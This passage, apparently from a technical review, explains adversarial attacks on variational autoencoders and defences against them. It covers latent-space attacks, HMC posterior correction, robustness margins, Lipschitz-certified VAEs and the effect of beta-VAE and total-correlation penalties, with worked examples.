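Kuzina and colleagues questioned other numbers from the same experiments. Their own VAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 261 on ColorMNIST, compared with about 1,370 for the models of Cemgil and colleagues. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 2.1, compared with roughly 12 to 15 for those models. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in both works and wrote that they were in contact with Cemgil and colleagues about it.

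The discrepancy still seems to have no published explanation. Kuzina's doctoral thesis, *Mapping the Invisible* (2026), returned to making learned codes robust, but its abstract does not mention the discrepancy. The remedies did not cause it, because the ordinary VAE of Cemgil and colleagues had an error of 1,369, almost the same as their robust models. A different architecture, decoder variance or error scaling could explain the discrepancy, as could a bug. Comparisons among the rows of the table above are therefore safer than comparisons with models that other researchers trained.

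AVAE also seems to give up a little image quality for its robustness. On ColorMNIST, its reconstructions and generated images were slightly worse than the ordinary VAE's, and Cemgil and colleagues left open whether this is unavoidable. In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues propose deterministic autoencoders to avoid this trade-off.

### Is the encoder or the model at fault?

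Exact inference with the same decoder should resist attack if the encoder's errors cause the vulnerability. If the model itself is fragile, the attack will also move the exact posterior to the wrong place, and a more accurate encoder would reproduce the failure.

In the experiment in the last row of the table above, Cemgil and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE, froze its decoder, and continued training the encoder only on images generated from the prior. Accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 5.8% to 72.8%. The decoder and the prior define the exact posterior, and neither changed, so most of the weakness at that radius lay in the encoder. The new encoder may still not be close to the exact posterior, since the extra term could make it smoother than Bayes' rule requires.

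Kuzina and colleagues made a more direct argument. Write x for the original image and x+d for the altered one. Their lemma states that, if log p(z|x) is smooth enough in x,

KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x+d)) = o(‖d‖),

which means that the divergence between the two exact posteriors shrinks faster than the size of the change. The proof expands log p(z|x+d) around x. The part proportional to d averages to zero over the posterior, because probabilities must still add up to 1 after any change to x. What remains is of higher order.

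The lemma is correct but has little bearing on real attacks. It holds only in the limit as the change in the input approaches zero, and an attack at radius 0.2 is well outside that limit. The same proof also works for any smooth encoder, however fragile. For example, if an encoder multiplies a single number by 1,000 and has standard deviation σ, changing the input by d gives a divergence of (1,000d)²/(2σ²), which also shrinks faster than d. The lemma puts no limit on the factor in front of d², which is what matters for an attack.

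For the exact posterior, that factor depends on the decoder variance v. In the linear model, changing x by an amount d along a direction that the code retains, with a decoder column of length w, gives

KL = w²/(w² + v) × d²/(2v).

Changing the input by 0.1 along x1 produces a posterior whose KL divergence from the original is 0.019 nats when v = 0.25. The divergence rises to 50 nats when v = 0.0001, and the two posteriors then hardly overlap. A small change in the input can therefore move an exact posterior a long way relative to its own spread.

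A nonlinear decoder can also make the code jump. Suppose two distant codes are equally likely under the prior, their outputs are a distance of 1 apart, and v = 0.001. For an input 0.01 to one side of the midpoint between the outputs, the code with the nearer output is about 22,000 times as probable as the other. Moving the input by 0.02, to the other side of the midpoint, reverses the odds. A classifier that uses the code could then change its answer, even with exact inference.

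The reconstruction is better protected. When v is small, the exact posterior concentrates on codes whose outputs are nearest to the input. If the reconstruction of x is at distance e from x, it is at most e + ‖d‖ from x+d, so the output nearest to x+d is no farther away than that. By the triangle inequality, the reconstructions of x and x+d differ by at most 2(e + ‖d‖). If the VAE can reconstruct a picture of a kitten well, a small change to the picture cannot make exact inference return something very different in pixel distance. When an attack on such a model produces an unrelated picture, the encoder has returned a code that fits its input poorly.

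### Correcting the code with the decoder

Kuzina and colleagues tested an approximation to exact inference. Their defence leaves the trained VAE unchanged and adds a correction after encoding, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method for sampling from a distribution whose density is known only up to a constant. HMC suits the exact posterior because p(x|z)p(z) is easy to compute but the normalising constant, p(x), is not.

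HMC treats −log p(x|z) − log p(z) as the height of a landscape over codes. It starts at the encoder's code, gives that code a random push, and follows its path in small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the sequence of codes approach samples from the exact posterior. For MNIST, the defence repeats the push, path and accept-or-reject decision 500 times, with 20 small steps each time. It needs the decoder and the altered image, but not the original.

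Their bound on the result has three parts. Let q_t(z|x+d) be the distribution of the code after t rounds of HMC. Then

TV(q_t(z|x+d), q(z|x)) ≤ TV(q_t(z|x+d), p(z|x+d)) + √(½ KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x+d))) + √(½ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))).

The first part of the bound is the sampler's remaining error, which goes to zero as t grows. The second is the movement of the exact posterior, to which the lemma applies. The third is the encoder's error on the original image, and neither more sampling nor a smaller attack reduces it. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information once the third part reaches 1, which happens at a divergence of 2 nats. The bound explains why the defence could work but does not guarantee that it does.

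The measured effect of HMC was large for reconstructions and smaller for classification. Each cell below gives the result without and then with HMC, for untargeted attacks on 50 images with ten starting points per image. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the original and altered images, and 1 means they are identical. Accuracy refers to a linear classifier applied to the codes.

| Data and measure | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
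|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similarity | n/a | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.76 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% | 5% → 19% |
| FashionMNIST, similarity | n/a | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| FashionMNIST, accuracy | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% | 1% → 13% |
| ColorMNIST, similarity | n/a | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.19 → 0.90 |
| ColorMNIST, digit accuracy | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% | 2% → 11% |
| ColorMNIST, colour accuracy | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% | 6% → 62% |

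On MNIST and ColorMNIST, the altered image evidently still contained most of what the decoder needed to reproduce the original, but the encoder had mapped it to the wrong part of the latent space. On FashionMNIST, the correction recovered much less, either because the exact posterior had moved or because 1,000 rounds of HMC were too few to reach it.

The likely reason accuracy drops without an attack is that Kuzina and colleagues trained the classifier on the encoder's means and then gave it samples from HMC, which follow a different distribution. A classifier trained on corrected codes might do better. HMC also reduced the reconstruction error on unaltered MNIST images from 579 to 478, so the encoder's codes were not the best available even without an attack. However, 500 rounds of correction on MNIST took 0.05 seconds per image, about 500 times as long as encoding alone.

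Kuzina and colleagues also checked whether HMC moves attacked codes back to where the original image's exact posterior is high. They could not compute p(z|x) itself, but p(x) cancels in the ratio of its values at two codes. For 500 attacks on MNIST at radius 0.1, they computed

log p(x|z_1) + log p(z_1) − log p(x|z_2) − log p(z_2),

where x is the original image, z_1 is its code and z_2 is the code of the altered image. A high value means that the attacked code explains the original badly. HMC shifted the values downwards, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution (p = 0.029). The correction used only the altered image, so the result suggests that the exact posteriors of the two images still had much in common. It does not directly test whether the encoder was wrong about the altered image, which would require the same ratio with x+d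 in place of x.

### An attacker who knows about the correction

The HMC results in the table are all for attackers who ignore the defence. Kuzina and colleagues also tried an attack that accounts for it, searching for the change d that moves the code furthest after HMC has run. At every radius they tried, up to 1, the reconstructions of the original and altered images were about as similar to each other as the images themselves, so the attack added almost no difference beyond what was already visible in the input.

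At large radii, attacks that ignored HMC covered the digit with meaningless noise, while attacks that took it into account redrew the digit, turning a 4 into a 0 in one case and into a 9 in another. The exact posterior should change when the image shows a different digit, so the posterior changes caused by redrawing are not inference errors in the same sense as those caused by noise.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. HMC makes new random choices each time it runs, so the attacker's gradient changes from one step to the next. Kuzina and colleagues suggested that this makes a suitable d harder to learn, so their search may have failed partly because of this noise rather than because the exact posterior is stable. They used only projected gradient descent and left stronger attacks, tailored to a particular defence, to future work.

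## How small a change to the input is enough

An attacker needs an input that shares the target's posterior and also lies close to the original image. Suppose the encoder's mean has to shift by Δμ to reach its value for the target. A small change d to the input moves the mean by approximately Jd, where J is the encoder Jacobian, so the attacker has to solve Jd = Δμ. The shortest solution is

d = J⁺Δμ, with J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹.

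J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, and this formula for it holds when the rows of J are linearly independent. Every other solution is J⁺Δμ plus a vector from the null space of J. Adding that vector doesn't change the mean, and because it is perpendicular to J⁺Δμ, it makes d longer. An attacker who also has to match the variances can add the derivatives of the variances to J as extra rows.

### The shortest change in the linear example

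For a linear encoder the formula is exact. In the running example, the posterior means of (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) differ by 0.968 in the first code dimension and agree in the second, and all inputs have the same posterior variances. The encoder's first mean is 0.484 x1 + a x3, where a is the stray coefficient that survives training because x3 is 0 in every training example. The shortest change that carries (1, 1, 0) to the posterior of (−1, 1, 0) has length

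0.968 / √(0.484² + a²).

| Stray coefficient a | Shortest change (x1, x2, x3) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact posterior) | (−2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (−0.97, 0, −1.00) | 1.39 |
| 1 | (−0.38, 0, −0.78) | 0.87 |
| 10 | (−0.005, 0, −0.097) | 0.097 |

Without a stray coefficient, the attacker has to change x1 from 1 to −1, which replaces the original with the target. With a coefficient of 10, a change of 0.097, nearly all in x3, is enough. The exact posterior barely moves, with its first mean going from 0.484 to 0.482, but the encoder returns −0.484, which is 3.9 posterior standard deviations away.

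Compression alone therefore does not make attacks small. The exact encoder discards x3 completely, but the nearest input with the target's posterior is still 2 away. A steep response along the directions in which the data vary does not make attacks small either. Doubling the coefficient of x1 would make the code move twice as fast but also put the target's code twice as far away, so the shortest change would still be 2. A steep response in a direction absent from the data does allow smaller attacks, because it moves the attacker's code without moving the target's.

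Compression can reduce the change an attacker needs to make, since only the features that the code keeps have to match. The input (−1, 1, 3) is 3.6 away from (1, 1, 0), but the exact encoder gives it the same posterior as (−1, 1, 0), so changing (1, 1, 0) by 2 is enough to match that posterior.

One steep direction does not bring every target within reach. Even with a = 10, moving from (1, 1, 0) to the posterior of (1, −1, 0) takes a change of 2, because x3 has no effect on the second mean. The singular value decomposition of J gives the general rule. It finds perpendicular directions u_i in code space and, for each one, the distance s_i that the code moves along it per unit of the most effective change to the input. Then

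‖d‖² = Σ_i (u_i·Δμ)² / s_i².

A small change to the input is enough to reach a target unless a large part of the required latent shift lies along a direction in which the encoder's output moves little as the input changes.

A coefficient of only 0.36 on each of 784 pixels has the same effect as a coefficient of 10. The shortest change that shifts the code by 0.968 then alters each pixel by about 0.0035, which is less than one step on a 256-level scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A random change of the same total length would typically move the code only 1/28 as far.

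In a nonlinear encoder, J varies from image to image, so applying the formula once only estimates the shortest change. An iterative attack accounts for this variation by recomputing the gradient at every step.

### The first attacks

In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues attacked two VAEs: a fully connected one with 20 code dimensions, trained on black-and-white MNIST digits, and a convolutional one with 100 code dimensions, trained on SVHN house numbers. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair with 100 values of the constant C, which balances the size of the change against how closely the result matches the target. They measured the change as a fraction of the distance between original and target, so a change of size 1 is as large as replacing the original with the target.

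Changes as small as those that fool image classifiers had almost no effect on the reconstructions. Larger changes moved the reconstruction toward the target almost in proportion to their size. The improvement stopped once the altered image's code nearly matched the target's, well before the size of the change reached 1. SVHN images required much less change than MNIST images, and VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, whose codes contain no noise.

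The linear approximation predicts this proportionality, since moving the code a tenth of the way takes a tenth of the change. In the running example, the improvement would stop at 1 for the exact encoder and at 0.048 with a stray coefficient of 10. But stopping below 1 is not by itself evidence of a stray response, because the attacker does not need to copy details that the code discards.

Tabacof and colleagues found a similar proportionality in the scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. The conversion turns a gradual change in the scores into a sudden switch of label. A reconstruction has no such switch, which helps explain why Tabacof and colleagues found autoencoders much harder to attack.

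In 2017, Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN adds a third network that learns to tell decoded images from real ones. Most of the published results are for this model because it gave sharper reconstructions. The latent codes had 50 dimensions for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for the CelebA faces. The latent attack minimised the distance between the two posterior means and ignored the variances.

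On MNIST, the average change had a length of 2.96, or 0.105 per pixel (root mean square). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning nine black pixels white would be a change of about the same length. The average length was 2.80 on SVHN (0.051 per colour value) and 9.78 on CelebA (0.088). As a control, Kos and colleagues added random noise to MNIST images at the same magnitude as an attack, and the reconstructions did not change significantly.

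To count successes automatically, they encoded each reconstruction again and classified the result. When the target was the average code of a digit class, the attack turned a 1 into any other digit at least 96% of the time. It turned a 0 into a 1 only 11% of the time and into an 8 only 12%. All these attacks gave the same relative weight to matching the target code and keeping the input change small, so the differences probably reflect how far the code had to move and how strongly the encoder responded in that direction.

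In another attack, they tried only to make a classifier of the codes choose a given digit. The attack fooled the classifier on almost every image, but images aimed at the digit 4 consistently failed to decode into a recognisable 4. A code can thus cross a classifier's boundary into another class without coming close to that class's usual codes.

Success rates also don't measure how visible the change is. In one set of 12 attacked house numbers, 11 decoded to the target digit, 0. But two of the 12 altered inputs already looked like zeros, and another two could be read as either the original digit or a zero.

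In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reduced the trade-off between the two aims to a single number. They plotted the remaining distance between reconstruction and target against the size of the change, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means more resistance to attack. If the distance falls in a straight line to zero at a change of size h, the area is h/2. In the running example, the area would be 0.5 for the exact encoder and about 0.02 with a stray coefficient of 10.

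They tested 20 pairs of images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They attacked two ordinary VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that generates an image in steps and can use an attention mechanism to focus on part of it. The table gives the average area over the three datasets.

| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
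| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

An area of 0.25 corresponds to a straight line that reaches the target when the change to the input is about half the distance between the two images. No attack reproduced the target well without immediately visible changes to the input. Attacks on the codes of 16-step DRAW models mostly failed, but those models were less safe than this suggests. Without attention, attacking the reconstruction directly brought the area down from 0.75 to 0.26, about the same as for an ordinary VAE, so the latent attack had apparently missed changes that would have worked.

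In 2021, *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* described much less visible attacks on NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE trained on CelebA. A hierarchical VAE has several levels of codes, and the encoder infers each level from the image and the levels above it. The attack matched only the top levels, on the assumption that the lower ones carry fine detail. The experiment combined 15 original images with 3 target images and limited the norm of the change to 1. The table gives the structural similarity between images.

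| Top levels attacked | Altered input and original | Their reconstructions | Reconstructions of altered input and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The altered inputs looked almost the same as the originals, but their reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction. With eight levels, the reconstruction stayed slightly closer to the original's than to the target's, probably because each extra level adds conditions that the same small change has to meet. Even the best attacks produced only partial matches, with a similarity of 0.65, well below 1. A system that kept the input could also detect the attacks, because altered images scored worse than real ones on a version of the ELBO that uses only the upper levels' inferred codes.

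### A margin of safety around an image

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) asked how much an input can change before its reconstruction becomes unreliable, since a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe.

They take the decoded mean code, g(μ(x)), as the reference reconstruction. A VAE is r-robust to a change d if a randomly drawn code for x+d decodes to within a distance r of this reference more often than not. The margin R(x) is the radius around x within which every change satisfies this condition. Their bound is

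R(x) ≥ σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖_F,

up to terms that vanish for small changes. Each factor has a separate role:

- σ_min is the smallest posterior standard deviation of any code dimension. A shift in the mean matters less when the code is already noisy.
- p is the probability that a code for the unaltered x decodes to within r of the reference. Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts it into a number of standard deviations: 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99.
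- ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the encoder Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mean never moves faster than this per unit of change in the input, to first order.

The proof assumes the worst possible decoder. This decoder has a flat boundary in code space, with good reconstructions on one side and bad ones on the other. The codes for x fall on the good side with probability p, so the mean is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. An attack that moves the mean to the boundary reduces the probability of a good reconstruction to one half. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, implies that no other arrangement of good and bad regions makes this probability fall faster. The boundary is closest when it is perpendicular to the dimension with the least noise, so the mean can safely move by up to σ_min Φ⁻¹(p). Dividing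 by the Frobenius norm converts this distance into a change in the input.

In the running example, the smallest standard deviation is 0.25. With p = 0.9, which corresponds to r of about 1, the mean can move by 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The exact encoder's Jacobian has entries 0.484 and 0.866, so its norm is 0.99 and the margin is at least 0.32. A stray coefficient of 10 raises the norm to 10.05 and lowers the bound to 0.03. These margins are smaller than the targeted changes of 2 and 0.097 because a reconstruction can move outside the allowed radius long before it resembles the target.

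The bound is also somewhat pessimistic, because it combines the noise of the least noisy dimension with the response of all dimensions. Measuring each dimension's response against its own noise would give 0.66 for the exact encoder. With the stray coefficient, it would still give 0.03, because a single steep direction dominates both calculations.

For a ReLU network, the first-order approximation is exact as long as the margin fits inside the region where the network is linear. If the margin extends beyond that region, the bound is only an estimate, because the encoder may become steeper a short distance from x. The analysis also assumes that the attack changes the encoder's means but not its standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues tested this assumption on 25 inputs each from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that most of the damage came from changes in the means.

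They then compared the bound with margins they estimated by attacking five trained networks. The two rose together almost linearly, and the bound was fairly tight, but a stronger attack might have given smaller estimates.

Camuto and colleagues tested the effect of noise by training VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. The estimated margin for r = 4 increased with the constant. Under attack, the codes of the noisier models also gave the original image a higher likelihood. The researchers did not run a matching experiment on the Jacobian, because penalising its norm made the VAE worse at generating images and the models hard to compare.

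The margin depends on how large the noise is relative to how much the encoder's means change with the input. If an encoder doubled all its means and standard deviations and the decoder adjusted to match, the margin would stay the same. In the experiment, an encoder could have offset the added noise by spreading its means further apart, but the KL term penalizes that. Too much noise makes reconstructions of the unaltered image vary so widely that p falls below one half, and the VAE is then not r-robust even without an attack.

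### The direction of steepest response

The Frobenius norm combines the encoder's response in all directions into one number. An attacker wants to know which direction is best. Khan and Storkey find it with a pullback metric, which measures the length of a change to the input by how far it moves the code. With J_μ for the Jacobian of the mean and J_σ for that of the standard deviation, the expected metric is

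G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

To first order, dᵀGd is the average squared distance that a sampled code moves when the input changes by d and the random draw ε stays the same. The cross terms between the two Jacobians disappear because ε has mean zero.

G is symmetric, so any d is a sum of components c_i along its perpendicular eigenvectors, and

dᵀGd = Σ_i λ_i c_i²,

where λ_i are the eigenvalues. The squares of the components add up to ‖d‖². The sum is therefore largest when the whole change lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, called the leading eigenvector. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* had used the same reasoning for its untargeted attack, but with the Jacobian of the mean only.

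In the running example, the exact encoder's eigenvalues are 0.75 along x2, 0.23 along x1 and 0 along x3. A change of 0.1 along x2 moves the code by 0.09. With a stray coefficient of 10, the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along x3 and its eigenvalue is 100.2. A change of 0.1 along this eigenvector moves the code by 1.

This direction is optimal only for an attacker who wants to move the code as far as possible in Euclidean distance. The KL divergence measures shifts relative to the posterior's noise, so the best direction under KL can be different. Per unit of input change, the exact encoder's code moves 1.94 standard deviations along x1 but only 1.73 along x2, so x1 is the better direction under KL. For a targeted attack, the best direction is J⁺Δμ, which may be far from the leading eigenvector.

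Khan and Storkey tested the attack on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA by taking a single step along the leading eigenvector. At a step size of 0.52, the reconstructions differed significantly from the originals, and at 0.74 the damage was much worse, while the inputs looked almost unchanged. Their formula multiplies the step size by the eigenvalue, so these step sizes are not the lengths of the changes and cannot be used to compare this attack with others.

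They proposed two scores for robustness. The first is the largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast the code can move. The second is the von Neumann entropy, −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i, which is meant to measure how unevenly the eigenvalues are distributed, with lower values indicating a more even response. This reading is doubtful because the entropy of eigenvalues that sum to 1 is highest when they are all equal, so the largest eigenvalue is the safer score.

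As a remedy, they trained the VAE with mixup, blending pairs of images and their codes with the same random weight α:

x_m = αx_i + (1 − α)x_j and z_m = αz_i + (1 − α)z_j.

The penalty consists of the distance between z_m and the encoder's code for x_m, and the distance between x_m and the decoder's output for z_m. Khan and Storkey drew the blending weight α from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends stay close to one of the two images. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue, and the reconstructions remained good on visual inspection. They published the scores as histograms, without summary statistics.

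Mixup cannot correct the encoder's response to a direction that is absent from all training images. In the running example, x3 is 0 in every training input, and therefore in every blend, so the penalty does not affect the stray coefficient. In real images, most directions vary at least slightly, and the encoder uses the same weights for many of them, so mixup can still reduce the response where the data vary little.

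### Training for a guaranteed margin

An estimate from the Jacobian at one image holds only near that image, and only after training. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) instead limited how steep the networks could become anywhere. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. If the encoder's mean has constant K_e, the input must change by at least ‖Δμ‖/K_e to reach a target whose code is ‖Δμ‖ away. This bound holds exactly, even for large changes and nonlinear encoders.

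Barrett and colleagues enforced the limit layer by layer. In a network of L layers, they kept each weight matrix from stretching any vector, used an activation function that only sorts values within groups, and multiplied each layer's result by the L-th root of K. The layers' constants multiply, so the whole network has constant K.

Their guarantee concerns the reconstruction. If K_d is the decoder's constant, two reconstructions can be more than r apart only if their codes are more than r/K_d apart. Part of the distance between codes comes from the attack, which moves the mean by at most K_e‖d‖, and the rest comes from the encoder's noise. With the noise fixed in advance at standard deviations σ, Markov's inequality gives a simple bound. The reconstructions of x and x+d are within r of each other more often than not for any change shorter than

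√(½(r/K_d)² − 4‖σ‖²) / K_e.

The formula doesn't depend on the input x, so the guarantee covers every input, and an engineer can choose the margin before training. For r = 8 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, values from the MNIST experiments, the guaranteed margin is 0.22 if both constants are 5 and 0.05 if both are 10.

These guarantees are weak in two ways. A distance of 8 between reconstructions is equivalent to turning 64 black pixels white, which may be enough to change one digit into another. The margins are also small compared with the average change of 2.96 in the MNIST attacks of Kos and colleagues, although those attacks were on a different model. Barrett and colleagues found that the margins estimated by attack were larger than the guaranteed ones, as expected from a worst-case bound. They recommend the method when robustness must be guaranteed, even at a lower level than the model shows in practice.

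Reconstruction quality fell as the estimated margin rose. Useful constants lay between about 5 and 10. Smaller ones made reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the VAE about as easy to attack as an ordinary one. The constrained encoders also spread their codes far beyond the prior, so codes drawn from the prior seldom fell where the decoder had been trained. Barrett and colleagues corrected this by giving the KL term more weight.

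A Lipschitz limit caps a stray response but does not remove it. In the running example, the exact encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 0.866, set by its response to x2, so this is the tightest limit it can meet. That limit still allows a stray coefficient of up to 0.72, because the first code dimension responds less steeply to the data than the second. With that coefficient, the shortest input change that reaches the posterior of (−1, 1, 0) has length 1.12 instead of 2. This is much longer than 0.097, but the encoder's error still makes the attack easier.

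Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, put the worst case into the training objective. Their method replaces each pixel with the interval of values within a chosen distance of the original. It then computes intervals layer by layer through the encoder, the sampled code and the decoder. It combines the largest possible KL term with the largest possible reconstruction error to get a lower bound on the ELBO that holds for any allowed change. Training maximises this bound instead of the ordinary ELBO.

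Unlike the ordinary objective, the worst-case objective penalizes a large stray coefficient a. If each coordinate of the input (1, 1, 0) can change by up to 0.1, the first posterior mean stays between 0.44 and 0.53 when a = 0. When a = 10, it can range from −0.56 to 1.53, which increases the largest possible KL term by about 1 nat and also allows larger reconstruction errors.

The guarantee covers the ELBO of the altered image and hence its log-likelihood. A high guaranteed value limits attacks on the reconstruction, because an altered image of a kitten that decoded to an unrelated picture would have a large reconstruction error and so a low ELBO. But the guarantee does not cover the code. Two distant codes may decode to similar images, so a classifier that takes the code as input could still label the altered image differently.

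In experiments on simple examples, VAEs trained against larger changes assigned a higher likelihood to images under strong attacks but a lower one to unaltered images. Condessa and Kolter considered only attacks that make a normal image look improbable. They left to future work attacks that alter an abnormal input until the model assigns it a high likelihood, although these are the attacks an anomaly detector has to withstand.

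## Whether a heavier KL penalty makes the attack harder

Raising β, the weight on the KL term, is the simplest defence against latent-space attacks, since it changes a single number in the training objective. It also looks self-defeating, because a heavier KL term makes posteriors more alike, and the attacker is trying to do the same to two of them. The main experiments, published between 2019 and 2022, have produced conflicting results about whether it works.

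### The best posterior of a beta-VAE

For a fixed decoder, Camuto and colleagues proved that the best posterior under the beta-VAE objective is

q(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z)^(1/β).

Their proof uses the calculus of variations, but rearranging the objective gives the same result. Write q* for the distribution on the right and Z for the constant that makes it integrate to 1. Then

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

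Z does not depend on q, so the objective is highest when the last divergence is zero, which means q = q*.

With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With β = 10, the evidence from the image counts for a tenth as much. As β grows, the posterior approaches the prior, which is normally broader, so the posterior widens. Statisticians call this reweighted distribution a tempered posterior.

For a Gaussian decoder, raising the likelihood to the power 1/β has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the decoder variance v by β, so the formulas for the linear VAE still hold with βv in place of v. The table applies them to the running example, where the data have variances 4, 1 and 0 and v is 0.25. It compares the untouched inputs (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), with the decoder retrained for each β.

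| β | Encoder's coefficient for x1 | Posterior standard deviation, first dimension | Divergence between the two posteriors (nats) | Distance between the two reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As β increases, the posteriors widen and the encoder becomes less steep, as the argument for a heavier penalty requires. At β = 16, βv equals the largest variance in the data, and the whole code collapses.

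However, the heavier penalty does not reduce the stray coefficient a, which multiplies x3 in the encoder's first mean. If x3 is always 0 in training, a still gets no gradient. If x3 varies slightly, with standard deviation s, a non-zero a adds 8a²s² nats to the loss at every β below 16, because the effects of the larger weight and the wider posterior cancel. With a = 10, the shortest change that gives (1, 1, 0) the posterior of (−1, 1, 0) shrinks from 0.097 at β = 1 to 0.087 at β = 4 and 0.071 at β = 8, because the two codes are closer together and the stray response is as steep as before.

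### Does the encoder become less steep?

Camuto and colleagues based the second half of their argument on an approximation by Kumar and Poole (2020). It assumes a Gaussian decoder, piecewise-linear networks and an encoder covariance that is optimal to first order. Training a beta-VAE then roughly minimises

½‖x − g(μ(x))‖² + (β/2)‖Jx‖² + (β/2) log det(I + J_g J_gᵀ/β),

where J is the encoder Jacobian and J_g is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's mean output g. Camuto and colleagues concluded from the middle term that a larger β should produce encoders with smaller Jacobians.

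That conclusion is stronger than the term supports. The product Jx measures the encoder's response only in the direction of the input. In a ReLU network without constant terms, Jx equals the mean μ(x), so the middle term merely repeats the KL term's penalty on means far from zero. In the running example, the stray coefficient doesn't affect Jx because it multiplies x3 = 0.

The third term is more relevant to robustness, but it concerns the decoder. Each singular value s of J_g, the decoder's steepness along one direction of the code, adds (β/2) log(1 + s²/β). A steepness of 10 adds 2.3 at β = 1 and 12.0 at β = 10. The term includes every code direction, even those that the training images rarely use. A heavier KL term is therefore a direct reason to expect a flatter decoder, but only an indirect reason to expect a flatter encoder.

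The encoder flattened in trained networks too. Camuto and colleagues trained fully connected VAEs with 20 code dimensions on MNIST, with β at 0.1, 1 and 10. As β rose, the encoder's variance increased and the norm of its Jacobian fell. Captions in the appendix say that the norm increases, which is probably a slip. A likely reason for the flattening is that familiar and unfamiliar directions share weights.

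They then ran a maximum-damage attack on these VAEs, which has no target and pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the reference. The estimated robustness margin, which is how much an image can change before its reconstruction becomes unreliable, increased with β across the dataset. At high β, the attacked code still gave the original image a high likelihood, even when the attacker could make large changes. The evidence for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 is less direct. For both, they computed the theoretical lower bound on the margin, which also rose with β, and for FashionMNIST they also tested random noise.

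Camuto and colleagues warned that too large a β, like too much added noise, makes reconstructions vary too widely for any margin to exist. In the linear example, this variation eventually disappears as β grows. A collapsed VAE gives every input the same reconstruction, so no attack can change the output and the margin is unlimited. The model is useless, but the margin doesn't reflect this because it measures distance from the VAE's own reconstruction rather than from the original image.

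### Penalising dependence between code dimensions

Willetts and colleagues also wanted more overlap between posteriors, but they considered the ordinary beta-VAE too costly in reconstruction quality. They penalised the total correlation instead, which is

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)).

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior and q(z_j) is the distribution of its j-th dimension alone. The total correlation is zero when the dimensions are independent. It is one part of the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior:

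KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = TC + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

A beta-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the rest of the KL term at its normal weight. Training has to estimate q(z) from a batch of images, and with small batches the method behaves much like a beta-VAE. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024.

They reasoned that most gaps in the aggregate posterior are a form of dependence between dimensions, so the penalty should fill them without pushing every posterior towards the prior. Suppose half the codes lie near (2, 2) and half near (−2, −2), with standard deviation 0.1. The sign of one coordinate can then be predicted from the other, and the total correlation is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Spreading the codes equally over all four corners, (±2, ±2), brings it to zero, but the corners are still at least 40 standard deviations apart, with nothing in between. The total correlation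 can therefore be zero without any overlap between posteriors, and only experiments can show whether the penalty produces overlap. It did on CelebA faces with β = 10, where the posterior standard deviations of a beta-VAE levelled off while those of a beta-TCVAE reached higher values.

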